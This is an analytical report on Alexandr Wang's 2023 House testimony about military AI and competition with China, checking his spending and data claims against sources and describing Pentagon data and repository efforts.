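# Alexandr Wang and the 2023 House hearing "Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield"

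## The hearing and what each witness argued

On 18 July 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a public hearing, "Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield", on what was slowing the American military's use of AI. The best-known witness was Alexandr Wang, then the 26-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems. Wang called AI "China's Apollo Project", after the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, and asked for more money, usable military data, testing, new flagship projects and training. He testified alongside Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot.

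At the time of the hearing, ChatGPT was almost eight months old. It had introduced the general public to large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) had been working with AI for longer, and its Project Maven, which used AI to analyse imagery, dated from 2017. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), responsible for data and AI across the department, was much newer. A senior official marked its first anniversary the day after the hearing, according to *Data is "Ammo in AI Warfare"*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief. The office still existed in 2026, when its head addressed the same subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). By then the Pentagon was using the secondary name Department of War.

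### What kind of evidence a hearing produces

The subcommittee dealt with cyber, information technologies and innovation. Its parent, the House Armed Services Committee, oversees the Pentagon and drafts the annual National Defense Authorization Act, the main defence policy law, according to AIP's *House Armed Services Committee*. The formal purpose of a hearing is to gather information, which members often use to shape laws, though they do not have to legislate afterwards, according to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. A hearing cannot by itself change what the Pentagon does. The chairman wanted to learn how far the Pentagon had adopted AI, which structural obstacles stood in the way and how adversaries might use the technology, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Armed Services Committee Explores AI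 on the Battlefield* (2023).

Witnesses at a House hearing come by invitation, file a written statement in advance and summarise it aloud. Members then question them in five-minute turns, but there is no opposing side to cross-examine them, as there would be in a court. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) notes that most House committees rarely ask for an oath, and nobody swore in the three witnesses on 18 July. Witnesses from outside government must disclose the federal grants and contracts that they or the organisations they represent have received, so that members can take this funding into account when judging their views.

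The official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), shows how little time members had to check claims. The session ran from 9:00 to 10:31 a.m., and ten of the subcommittee's seventeen members asked questions. One of them, Richard McCormick, complained that he had time for about two questions. Another, William Keating, asked Wang to send written suggestions for faster purchasing of AI. The reply printed in the record was a single sentence saying that Scale was committed to working with his office and the committee. The transcript is good evidence of what the witnesses believed and wanted, but much weaker evidence that their figures were right, since no member had the time or the material to test them.

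The subcommittee's two leaders already largely believed that the United States was in a race. The chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, also led the House's select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He opened by saying that AI might make war more destructive, keep soldiers out of danger, or escape human control. He then said he had become convinced that the Chinese Communist Party would probably use AI "for evil" if it won the competition. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), began by saying he understood that China devoted almost ten times as large a share of its military budget to AI as the United States did.

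A week before the hearing, Gallagher had discussed AI with Elon Musk in a public online conversation. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Musk thought China would cooperate on global AI rules and that Gallagher doubted it. When a member raised the disagreement at the hearing, Wang sided with Gallagher.

### Wang's argument

Wang's opening statement contains a short argument, which can be set out in three steps:

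1. The country that integrates new technology into warfare most rapidly and effectively wins.
2. The Chinese Communist Party understands how AI could disrupt warfare and is investing heavily to take advantage of it.
3. The Pentagon must therefore adopt AI quickly, or the United States risks losing influence, technological leadership and democracy to its adversaries.

Wang spent very little time on the claim that the fastest adopter wins, although his conclusion depends on it. The one war-winning technology he named was the atomic bomb, an awkward precedent for AI because it was a single weapon that few states could build. Wang himself told Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that AI has a use in every military activity and is likely to be available to almost everyone. He also said that adoption must be effective as well as fast, and a military can buy a system quickly without using it well.

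He gave more detail about China. He said the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was investing in swarms of autonomous drones, autonomous vehicles and adaptive radar that could jam American sensors. China had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020, and he put its government spending on AI at roughly three times the American figure. But this is mostly evidence of investment, and his argument depends on integration. Wang's best attempt to connect the two was the history of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He said researchers in the United States invented the original techniques, but China paid for an industry to build facial recognition, deployed it across the country, and came to dominate the international rankings. If that history is right, inventing a technology does not secure the lead in using it. But the deployment he described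 was surveillance of China's own population, including the Uyghurs, which is an easier problem than using AI in combat against a capable enemy.

Wang listed the United States' advantages: the most talented scientists, the chipmaker Nvidia, the invention of the models behind ChatGPT, and the largest fleet of military hardware in the world. He told Keating that the country had "clearly raced ahead" in large language models and that Beijing would hold them back because they were so hard to censor. When Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, asked which military was ahead in using the latest AI, Wang called large language models "a jump ball", the basketball term for a ball that neither side yet holds. The two answers are consistent if the American lead was in inventing the models and the contest over military use was still open. In that case, the urgency of his argument rests on the Pentagon being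 slow to use what American companies build, rather than on American technology being behind. Most of his recommendations address that slowness.

He also gave personal reasons for caring about the subject. He grew up near Los Alamos National Laboratory, the birthplace of the atomic bomb, where his parents worked as physicists. He said an investors' trip to China four years before the hearing had unsettled him because he saw rapid progress in facial recognition and its use for repression. These experiences explain his interest but provide little evidence about how the two armed forces compare.

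His programme, which he named AI Overmatch, had five parts:

- Investment: more government money for AI, to keep the United States in the lead.
- Data: more AI-ready data, meaning data that the military has kept, collected in a usable place and labelled so that engineers can train or test a model on it.
- Test and evaluation: checks, before and during use, that a system does what it should in the conditions it will meet.
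- Pathfinder projects: funded flagship programmes that each apply AI to one military problem, of which Wang said none had begun since Project Maven.
- Training: rapid teaching of AI skills to the Pentagon's workforce.

Wang wanted every military service to send its data to a central repository, which he said the CDAO had a legal mandate to build. He said testing was how the Pentagon would put its ethical AI principles into practice. Those principles, adopted in February 2020, commit the Pentagon to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Scale already sold the government services in several of these areas.

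### Kitchen and Mahmoudian

Kitchen, a former CIA officer, made a similar recommendation but was more hopeful about the competition. His written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (Kitchen, 2023), divides the AI advantage into algorithms, data and hardware. He said that a year earlier he would have put the United States ahead in algorithms and China ahead in data, with neither clearly ahead in hardware, because American companies designed the most advanced chips but factories deep within China's sphere of influence made most of them. By July 2023 he thought the balance was moving towards the United States.

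His reasons were weaker on data than on algorithms or hardware. On algorithms, he pointed to the existing American lead in large language models and other generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). On hardware, he pointed to export controls that were limiting China's access to advanced chips, and he wanted to restrict Chinese cloud services as well. On data, he said that new models learned from the open internet, which might reduce the value of the Chinese state's access to its citizens' data, and he hoped that censorship would spoil much of what China collected. He also mentioned synthetic data, which AI systems generate for use in training, but when Khanna questioned him, he conceded that this was partly "aspirational" and that such data would only supplement real military data.

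Kitchen used the word "lifeline" to mean money as much as weapons. He believed that the United States had underfunded its military for years and that growth from AI could pay for a stronger one. He cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, but he did not say how much of that would reach the American defence budget. He also warned of AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks, and he criticised the European Union's planned AI rules, arguing that allies with different regulations will find it harder to fight together.

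Mahmoudian spoke for herself, not for DataRobot or the National AI Advisory Committee, the federal body on which she sat. She too called faster adoption "imperative". The uses she described were mostly undramatic, such as defending networks, translating and sorting intelligence reports, predicting when equipment will fail, and using sensors to spot fatigue and injury among soldiers. In her written statement, *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian* (2023), she cited Army figures attributing more than 10 million days of restricted duty a year to muscle, bone and joint injuries.

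She focused more than the other two on how an organisation controls AI once it has it. She argued that developers had too often treated ethics as an afterthought, and that well-meant systems had harmed the people they were supposed to help. She asked for training suited to each person's role and for governance, by which she meant rules and procedures covering a system from data collection to monitoring in use. She also argued that people should keep oversight, especially where a decision could be lethal.

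Mahmoudian argued that governance need not slow the military's adoption of AI. She considered long purchasing cycles a hazard themselves, because the data change while the Pentagon deliberates and the tool it finally receives may need retraining. She told Keating that standard evaluation procedures would shorten the process, since officials would not have to devise a new one for each product. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, suspected that human oversight would limit how widely the military could deploy AI. She gave him a similar answer, saying that a common set of policies could apply to every new use. Her reasoning is plausible, but it came from business practice, and she acknowledged that the military was not her area of expertise.

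No witness opposed faster adoption. They differed over how much the Pentagon needed to have in place first, and Kitchen was the most worried that safeguards would become a reason to wait. Their agreement deserves limited weight because there were only three of them, two worked for companies that sold AI products, and none thought the military should slow down or stay out of some uses. Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI* reported at the time that there was no meaningful discussion of whether the military should keep investing in AI-enabled weapons.

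### The documents and the press

Before adjourning, Gallagher entered three documents into the record. One was an article by Jared Cohen on "geopolitical swing states", countries that don't fit neatly into either the American or the Chinese camp. Another was Wang's November 2022 essay, "The AI War and How to Win It", from which Gallagher read a passage where Wang warned that the existing way of working "will result in ruin". The last was "Why AI Will Save the World" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, from which Gallagher chose lines where Andreessen named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. The additions strengthened the case for urgency and included no dissenting view.

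Reporters described much the same race with China but emphasised different obstacles. TIME led with the warning that the military must move quickly to compete with China, and noted that Wang had twice briefed the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The defence news site C4ISRNET focused on slow purchasing in *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023). Gizmodo led with the central database, while The Washington Times emphasised Wang's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons and did not mention Mahmoudian. A press release from Gallagher's office, carried by WisPolitics, promoted his exchanges on competition with China and on allies.

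Some quotations in this coverage differ from what people said at the hearing. C4ISRNET reported that Gallagher insisted in his opening statement that the United States "must not 'pause'" its work on AI, but that line is not in the transcript of his opening. It also quoted Mahmoudian as telling lawmakers a sentence about obsolete AI tools from her written statement, which she shortened when she spoke.

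## The spending figures behind the race with China

Wang told the subcommittee that China spent three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the PLA devoted about ten times as large a share of its budget to AI as the Pentagon did. Members repeated both figures. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked the witnesses what they feared most if China was investing "at least 3 times, and in some cases 10 times" the American amount. The two figures come from different sources, and the first is much weaker.

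### "Three times"

In his written statement, Wang compared $14.75 billion of Chinese spending in 2023 with $5.5 billion in the American budget request for fiscal 2024. The ratio is 2.7, which he rounded to three.

The Chinese figure of $14.75 billion comes from the market research firm IDC. *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported it as a forecast for the country's whole AI industry, so it covers far more than state spending. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) counts spending by all buyers on software, hardware and services that would not work without AI. Banks and retailers were the largest buyers worldwide, and automated customer service was among the leading uses. The Chinese figure therefore includes purchases such as a bank's chatbot.

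The American figure includes only federal money. Wang took it from the law firm Pillsbury's list of AI items in President Biden's budget request. Those items add up to about $5.3 billion, including $1.8 billion for the Pentagon, but some are not solely for AI. The $730 million for the Department of Energy, for example, also covers other projects at the national laboratories. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, put the government's request for AI research and development that year at $3.09 billion.

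So Wang compared one country's entire market with the other country's government. IDC's forecast allows a fairer comparison. It put the United States at more than half of the $154 billion world market, which is more than $77 billion and over five times the Chinese figure. China came third, behind Western Europe, and IDC expected China's market to grow more slowly than any other.

Government spending does not show a threefold Chinese lead either. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated that the Chinese state spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018. They were confident enough to rule out tens of billions of dollars a year. They concluded that China "probably isn't dramatically outspending" the American government, though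 they had not studied American spending in any depth. Their Chinese data were five years old by the time of the hearing.

Wang's wording shifted during the hearing. In his opening statement he said that China was on track to spend roughly three times as much as "the U.S. Government", which matched his sources. Shortly afterwards he said that "the U.S." was spending three times less than China. TIME reported the claim as a comparison of what the two countries spent on developing AI tools.

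Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, then objected that American companies were investing heavily too. Wang agreed that the total including private money was "an incredible sum", but said that what mattered was military uses, "where China is investing 3X more". His written comparison does not support that. China's $14.75 billion is not a military figure, and only about a third of the American $5.5 billion belonged to the Pentagon.

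### "Ten times"

The other comparison is based on real research into military spending. Wang told McCormick that the PLA spent between 1% and 2% of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon spent between 0.1% and 0.2%. Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* (2023) quoted the passage in full. Khanna had cited the same ratio when he opened the hearing. The underlying numbers come from CSET. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) tried to work out what the PLA was buying.

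The researchers started with 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts. The researchers searched them for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 candidates. After reading these, they removed 180, such as contracts for automatic drilling equipment. The remaining 343, or 1.9% of the public contracts, related to AI or autonomy.

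Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spent $86 billion a year on equipment and multiplied that by 1.9%, the AI share of contracts, to get $1.6 billion. This method assumes that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending, which holds only if an AI contract costs as much as an average one. Only 205 of the 343 AI contract notices gave a value. Those contracts were small, at around $240,000 each, and totaled about $49 million. The researchers called $1.6 billion a floor because they expected the most expensive AI projects to be secret, but the contracts alone do not show that spending was at least that high.

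The upper figure of $2.7 billion comes from Acharya and Arnold's earlier study and is even rougher. China's finance ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of its 2018 science and technology spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, which they thought highly unlikely, and that 60% of it paid for research and development. They also assumed that 1% to 10% of that research concerned AI, a range they borrowed from civilian programmes. The top of the range gives 19 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion. They asked readers not to cite the component figures in isolation.

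Fedasiuk and colleagues took their Pentagon figures from existing analyses of its 2020 budget, which estimated spending of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Wang quoted only the AI figure. The omission matters because the Chinese count includes autonomous systems, and even drones bought off the shelf. Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles.

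The table compares both versions of the Pentagon's spending with the same Chinese estimate, using the midpoint of each range. The last column shows how much the ratio changes if the true figures are at opposite ends of their ranges.

| Pentagon spending counted | PLA | Pentagon | PLA share divided by Pentagon share | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, as Wang had it | $2.15 billion, or 1.2% of $178 billion | $1.05 billion, or 0.15% of $693 billion | About 8 | 5 to 13 |
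| AI and autonomy | $2.15 billion, or 1.2% of $178 billion | $3.65 billion, or 0.53% of $693 billion | About 2.3 | 1.3 to 4.2 |

By Wang's own measure, the ratio is about eight, so "ten times" is a generous rounding. Counting spending on autonomy for both countries lowers the ratio to a little over two, and the Pentagon then spends more in dollars. Excluding autonomy for both gives a similar result. Without the 121 vehicle contracts, the method of Fedasiuk and colleagues gives a Chinese figure of about $1 billion, which is within the Pentagon's range for AI alone. CSET itself summarised the PLA's investment as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military".

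A share of the budget is also an odd measure of who is ahead, because military strength depends on what a military has bought, whatever fraction of its budget that took. The American defence budget was almost four times the size of the Chinese one, so if the two militaries had spent the same amount on AI, the Chinese share would have been almost four times as large. The share is some indication of priorities, and Wang was right on that point, since even on the fairer count the PLA appears to have given AI and autonomy a larger share of its budget.

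### What the count could be missing

The Chinese estimate is probably too low. About a quarter of the records in the 2020 collection were marked confidential or secret, and the study could provide little information about them. The largest public AI contract was worth only $3 million, so the PLA's equivalents of major American weapons programmes are almost certainly missing from the data. Public American budget documents also omit secret spending, but they reveal far more than Chinese ones do.

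The two ends of the Chinese range also measure different activities. The lower figure covers buying equipment, and the upper one covers research and development. A military pays for both, and adding them gives $4.3 billion. That total would fall within the Pentagon's range of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion for AI and autonomy, so one could not be confident that the United States was spending more.

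Adjusting for purchasing power also raises the PLA's figure. *Harnessed Lightning* states in a note that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar, which seems to misread a purchasing-power rate of a little over four yuan to the dollar. The market rate was about seven, so money converted at that rate bought roughly 1.6 times as much in China. This would raise the PLA's $2.15 billion to about $3.4 billion, close to the Pentagon's $3.65 billion. The adjustment is rough because general price levels are a poor guide to the cost of military equipment. It also doesn't support the "ten times" claim, because it raises the PLA's AI spending and its total budget by the same proportion.

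China's total military budget is also uncertain. The published figure omits several kinds of military spending, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the 2020 total at $252 billion. If that is right and the AI estimate stays the same, Wang's ratio of eight drops below six. The omitted spending would support his case only if much of it went to AI.

Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, made a better argument for concern. At the launch of a report by Govini, a data company that works for the government, he told reporters that the Pentagon had its largest research budget ever but was roughly standing still relative to China, according to Defense One. He said the United States could always outspend its rival in earlier competitions, but China could outspend the United States if it chose to. His argument is about China's capacity to spend, so it does not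 depend on China having already outspent anyone.

### Newer evidence on both sides

CSET later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a large language model, and checked a sample of the model's work by hand. The contracts in the 2,090 notices that included a value were worth $535.5 million in total.

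That total is a sum of visible prices over two years, so it does not update the $1.6 billion, which was an extrapolation to the whole equipment budget. It also does not show a tenfold rise from the $49 million visible in 2020, because the two studies searched different collections in different ways. The new data alone are better evidence of growth, and they show steady expansion in the part of the market that outsiders can see. Between May and December, the PLA published 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, an increase of a fifth, and their value rose by 12.5%.

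The study was mainly about who wins the contracts. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties took 11 of the top 15 places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. But of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes, though the state-owned companies' contracts were worth over four times as much on average. McCormick had told Wang that China has no private industry to compete with America's. The contracts show the PLA buying from hundreds of companies that report no state ownership, although many of them probably have informal ties to the state.

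iFlytek Digital's contracts give some support to Wang's account of how China turns surveillance into a wider industry. The company won 20, more than any other company outside the state sector, including one for speech processing and translation. It grew out of iFlytek, which helped build a voice-monitoring system for the Chinese authorities and played a large part in surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. Translating intercepted speech is very different from autonomous combat, but in this case the military has bought a technology also used for domestic control.

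Wang also told Slotkin that the PLA was investing "across the whole spectrum". In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years and found a similar breadth, from command and communications to cyber operations and targeting. Requests for proposals and contracts show what officers want and what suppliers have agreed to provide, but not whether the equipment works or troops can use it. Wang's argument most needed evidence on those last two points.

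The American figures have changed greatly. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The department gave them their own budget line for the first time, and most of the money was for aerial drones. To devote ten times as large a share of its budget to AI and autonomy, the PLA would have to spend about 13% of it on them.

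The request for fiscal 2027 went much further. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack), and also described a $29.5 billion plan for military supercomputers and data centres, called the AI Arsenal initiative. The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026) gives the total defence request as $1.5 trillion, so the computing plan alone would be about 2% of it, the top of the range Wang had given for the PLA.

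These figures are requests, and Congress decides what the Pentagon gets. The categories are also broader than AI, since a drone budget covers airframes and engines as well as software. McFaul and colleagues did not try to estimate the PLA's total spending on AI, so there is no matching Chinese number to compare with the new American ones. Wang's ratios described 2020 at best and do not reflect the Pentagon's current budget.

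### The forecast about censorship

Wang was more optimistic about large language models. He predicted to Keating that Beijing would hold them back, and he told LaLota that China would be more reluctant to invest in them. He pointed to new Chinese rules requiring AI to respect socialist values.

Wang's prediction that China would be reluctant to invest was wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the leading American systems on many reasoning tests, and let anyone download it. Alibaba and Moonshot also released strong models, and by 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese. Recorded Future, a security company, describes China's AI sector as "rapidly maturing" and advises Western governments to watch its generative AI companies closely. It also warns Western developers about distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs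 of another's, so some of China's progress may depend on American work.

Wang wrongly assumed that Beijing would not tolerate imperfect censorship. Chinese developers train their models to avoid forbidden subjects, and they also screen the answers. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Users sometimes get past these controls, and the authorities have accepted that risk for the sake of the technology. Wang's own testimony contained a hint of this, since a government determined to hold the technology back would not have allowed the launch of more than 79 large language models.

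Wang cited China's censorship as a reason to expect a lasting American advantage. That reason did not hold up, so the competition is closer than he forecast, even though his spending figures had exaggerated China's position.

### Is "race" the right word?

Some scholars object to the idea of an AI race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that the language is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages governments to see safety work as lost time and makes cooperation harder. A real race would increase those pressures. The term also suggests a finish line with a single winner, which fits a Moon landing much better than a technology with thousands of uses.

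Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify as an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals whose military spending rises unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre still worried that fear of falling behind could lead militaries to cut testing short and field systems that were not ready.

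The "three times" figure entered a congressional hearing as a weak comparison, became a claim about military spending within the morning, and reached the public as a plain fact. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the PLA regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a model for developing AI, so if Congress funds a programme out of alarm, the PLA may treat it as a reason for its own. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the "three times" figure affected either country's budget.

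Defenders of the race view reply that the rivalry exists whether or not anyone calls it a race. They argue that Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, that the PLA's published contracts are increasing, and that American restraint would not oblige China to stop. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told another House committee that "myths" about the competition were leading policymakers towards "a losing path". The testimony was titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (FDD, 2026).

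The reply is convincing about the rivalry, but it does not answer the objection about safety. A military can take a competitor seriously and still lose by buying systems that fail. The reply also does not excuse bad figures, because a government that overestimates its rival will spend money on the wrong problems. Scharre's point about scale was sound when he made it, but American requests have grown since 2023 and weakened it. The two governments have since begun to talk about limits on military AI, so rivalry has not ruled out every kind of cooperation.

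### Wang after 2023

Wang continued to talk about competition, but his view of its purpose changed. At the hearing, Khanna asked about Elon Musk's prediction that artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) was five or six years away. Wang called the concept ill-defined and said that such predictions often distracted from the decisions at hand.

Less than two years later, Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper is about AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. It argues that if a country tried to gain sole control of such a system, rival great powers would sabotage the project, at first perhaps with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear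 doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It advises against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence first.

This is hard to reconcile with Wang's earlier statements. He had called AI "China's Apollo Project" and told Congress that the fastest adopter wins. The paper still calls for the United States to compete, especially in making chips and using AI in its armed forces, and for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. But it warns that an outright American victory could start a war. Scale had given a simpler message in January 2025, when it bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

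In April 2025 Wang testified to Congress again, alongside Schmidt, at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on the energy and computing power that AI would need. He again described a contest with the Chinese Communist Party and presented data as central to it. By then DeepSeek had shown how close the contest was, and Wang had said publicly that its model roughly matched the best American ones.

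That June, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang as its chief AI officer. He gave up running Scale but kept a seat on its board. At Meta he took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after the kind of AI he had once told Khanna was a distraction.

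## Military data and faster adoption: what the programme records show

Wang thought the Pentagon's ability to use AI, however much it spent, depended first on data, and he returned to data throughout the hearing.

Wang reasoned that AI systems learn by finding patterns in large collections of examples, so the available examples limit what they can do. Commercial models had learned from essentially no military data, so he expected them to do badly on military problems. Sensors on American military hardware record data every day, but in the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Wang tells Matt Gaetz that much of it is on hard drives that units overwrite or leave in closets. If the Pentagon kept, pooled and labelled this data, he argued, it could gain an "insurmountable" advantage over the PLA.

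### From a recording to AI-ready data

A surveillance drone that films a road for an hour at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images. Someone has to copy the video off the drive before the next flight records over it, and note when and where the aircraft flew, which camera it carried and who may see the footage. Engineers convert the file into a format that other systems can read and list it in a catalogue so that people outside the unit can find it. Annotators draw boxes around the vehicles in some of the frames and label each one by type. Others check the labels, because a model trained on trucks labelled as missile launchers will repeat the mistake. The team then sets some footage aside for testing and looks for conditions it doesn't cover. If every flight took place over desert in summer, the model may fail to recognise the same vehicles in snow.

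This work is slow, and most military units cannot do it alone. Craig Martell, the first head of the CDAO, told the same subcommittee in March 2024 that data arrives in "a thousand different formats" and that converting it could take up all of a small team's time. His office wanted to offer conversion and labelling as services, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025).

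Martell also gave a reason to think any data advantage could be overcome. Models use the past to predict the future, so a model trained before a war gets worse as the fighting changes. Years of drone video from counterinsurgency campaigns may be of little help in a naval war in the Pacific. Wang said the Pentagon generated far more data than the PLA, but he gave no figure for the PLA. He also called the present contest over AI-ready military data a "jump ball".

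Khanna asked whether China's surveillance of its own citizens would help its armed forces. Wang said it would be "of very limited help", and Kitchen agreed that carefully prepared military data would matter most in combat. They were probably right about most weapons, since street cameras don't collect data on submarines, for example. But iFlytek's military contracts show that speech processing, at least, can transfer from surveillance to military use.

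Kitchen's hopes for synthetic data have a similar limit. A simulator can produce thousands of images of a tank in snow even if no drone has ever filmed one, but engineers still need real recordings to check whether the simulated snow matches what a real sensor would capture.

### What the 22 terabytes measured

Wang stated at least six times that the Pentagon generates 22 terabytes of data a day. His source was a Defense News article from April 2017, which attributed the figure to Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior defence intelligence official. Shanahan had been speaking to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the defence secretary on technology.

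In the official record of that meeting, the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), Shanahan gives 22 terabytes as the amount of data the Air Force's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems collected each day. SpaceNews, which drew on the same briefing, likewise described it as data from the Air Force's aerial and space sensors. The number therefore left out the Army, the Navy and the rest of the Air Force's data, and it was six years old when Wang applied it to the whole Pentagon. The true total in 2023 was almost certainly larger, so the mistake doesn't exaggerate his case, but it meant the members were discussing a total that nobody in the room had measured.

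Shanahan complained that analysts could not keep up with the data, whereas Wang said the Pentagon was wasting most of it. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the board, replied that 22 terabytes was not overwhelming for modern computing. Defense News noted that Facebook had reported handling more than 500 terabytes a day in 2012.

The volume of data is a poor guide to its usefulness. A thousand hours of empty ocean take up as much storage as a thousand hours of ships, but a model for recognising ships needs far more data that shows ships. William McRaven, a retired admiral on the board, recalled software in Iraq and Afghanistan that was supposed to predict where the next roadside bomb would go off. He said the software never worked and that talking to village elders was effective.

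Shanahan proposed starting with one manageable stream, the video from small drones used against insurgents, and delivering something useful within a year. Later that month the Pentagon set up Project Maven to do this, and Shanahan ran it. So the programme that Wang presented as a model began with one kind of recording and a specific use for it, well before anyone had pooled the Pentagon's data.

Wang's claim that the military wastes data has better support. In March 2024 Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the military was throwing out data from many F-35 fighter missions because it had nowhere to store it. Martell did not dispute this. He called such data "exhaust", could not say when the practice would end, and later referred the question to the F-35 programme's own data officer. The exchange does not show that the military wastes most of its data, as Wang claimed, and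 there is no public count of how much it wastes.

### The central repository

The legal mandate that Wang cited for the repository was looser than he suggested. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 232* allowed the Pentagon to try out data repositories for AI development. A year later, *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) changed "may" to "shall". The amended law requires repositories, in the plural, and tools for finding labelling errors and gaps in training data, but it does not require every service to send all its data to one place. It also gave the Pentagon until 1 July 2023 to brief Congress on its progress, but no member at the hearing 17 days later asked about the briefing.

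That December, the U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023) gave the head of the CDAO the power to "access and control" data that any part of the Pentagon collects. Martell had little desire to command the services, however, and told the subcommittee three months later that central offices should set policy and that the people closest to a problem understood it best. He described a system in which data could stay in different places, built mainly on a catalogue showing where data is and software connections through which an application can request it.

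This resembles what Schmidt recommended in 2017, when he said that consolidation meant turning thousands of data centres into hundreds, not into one massive store. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, another board member, worried about losing everything at once, as at the Library of Alexandria. Milo Medin, a Google executive, answered that scattered data is harder to protect, because a consolidated system can control access and log every user. A complete catalogue with working connections would give developers most of what Wang wanted from a central repository.

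In January 2024, after interviewing almost 100 data leaders, the Defense Innovation Board concluded in *Building a DoD Data Economy* that access to data was still the central obstacle. Earlier orders to share data had proved hard to carry out. According to the study, one cause, which Wang barely mentioned at the hearing, is that defence contractors often control the data their equipment produces, and Pentagon contracts rarely reward them for opening it up. For many of them, an open system means lost revenue. The board proposed that Congress require clear data rights in every Pentagon vendor agreement, while Martell suggested paying manufacturers for access to well-prepared data separately from the applications that use it.

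Advana, a platform that grew out of a 2017 law on management data, is the nearest thing to a single store. It held about 65.7 petabytes from 437 systems in May 2025, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). At 22 terabytes a day, the Air Force's sensors would have needed about eight years to collect that much. But the Pentagon built Advana mainly for business matters such as finance, logistics and readiness, rather than for the kind of recordings Wang had in mind.

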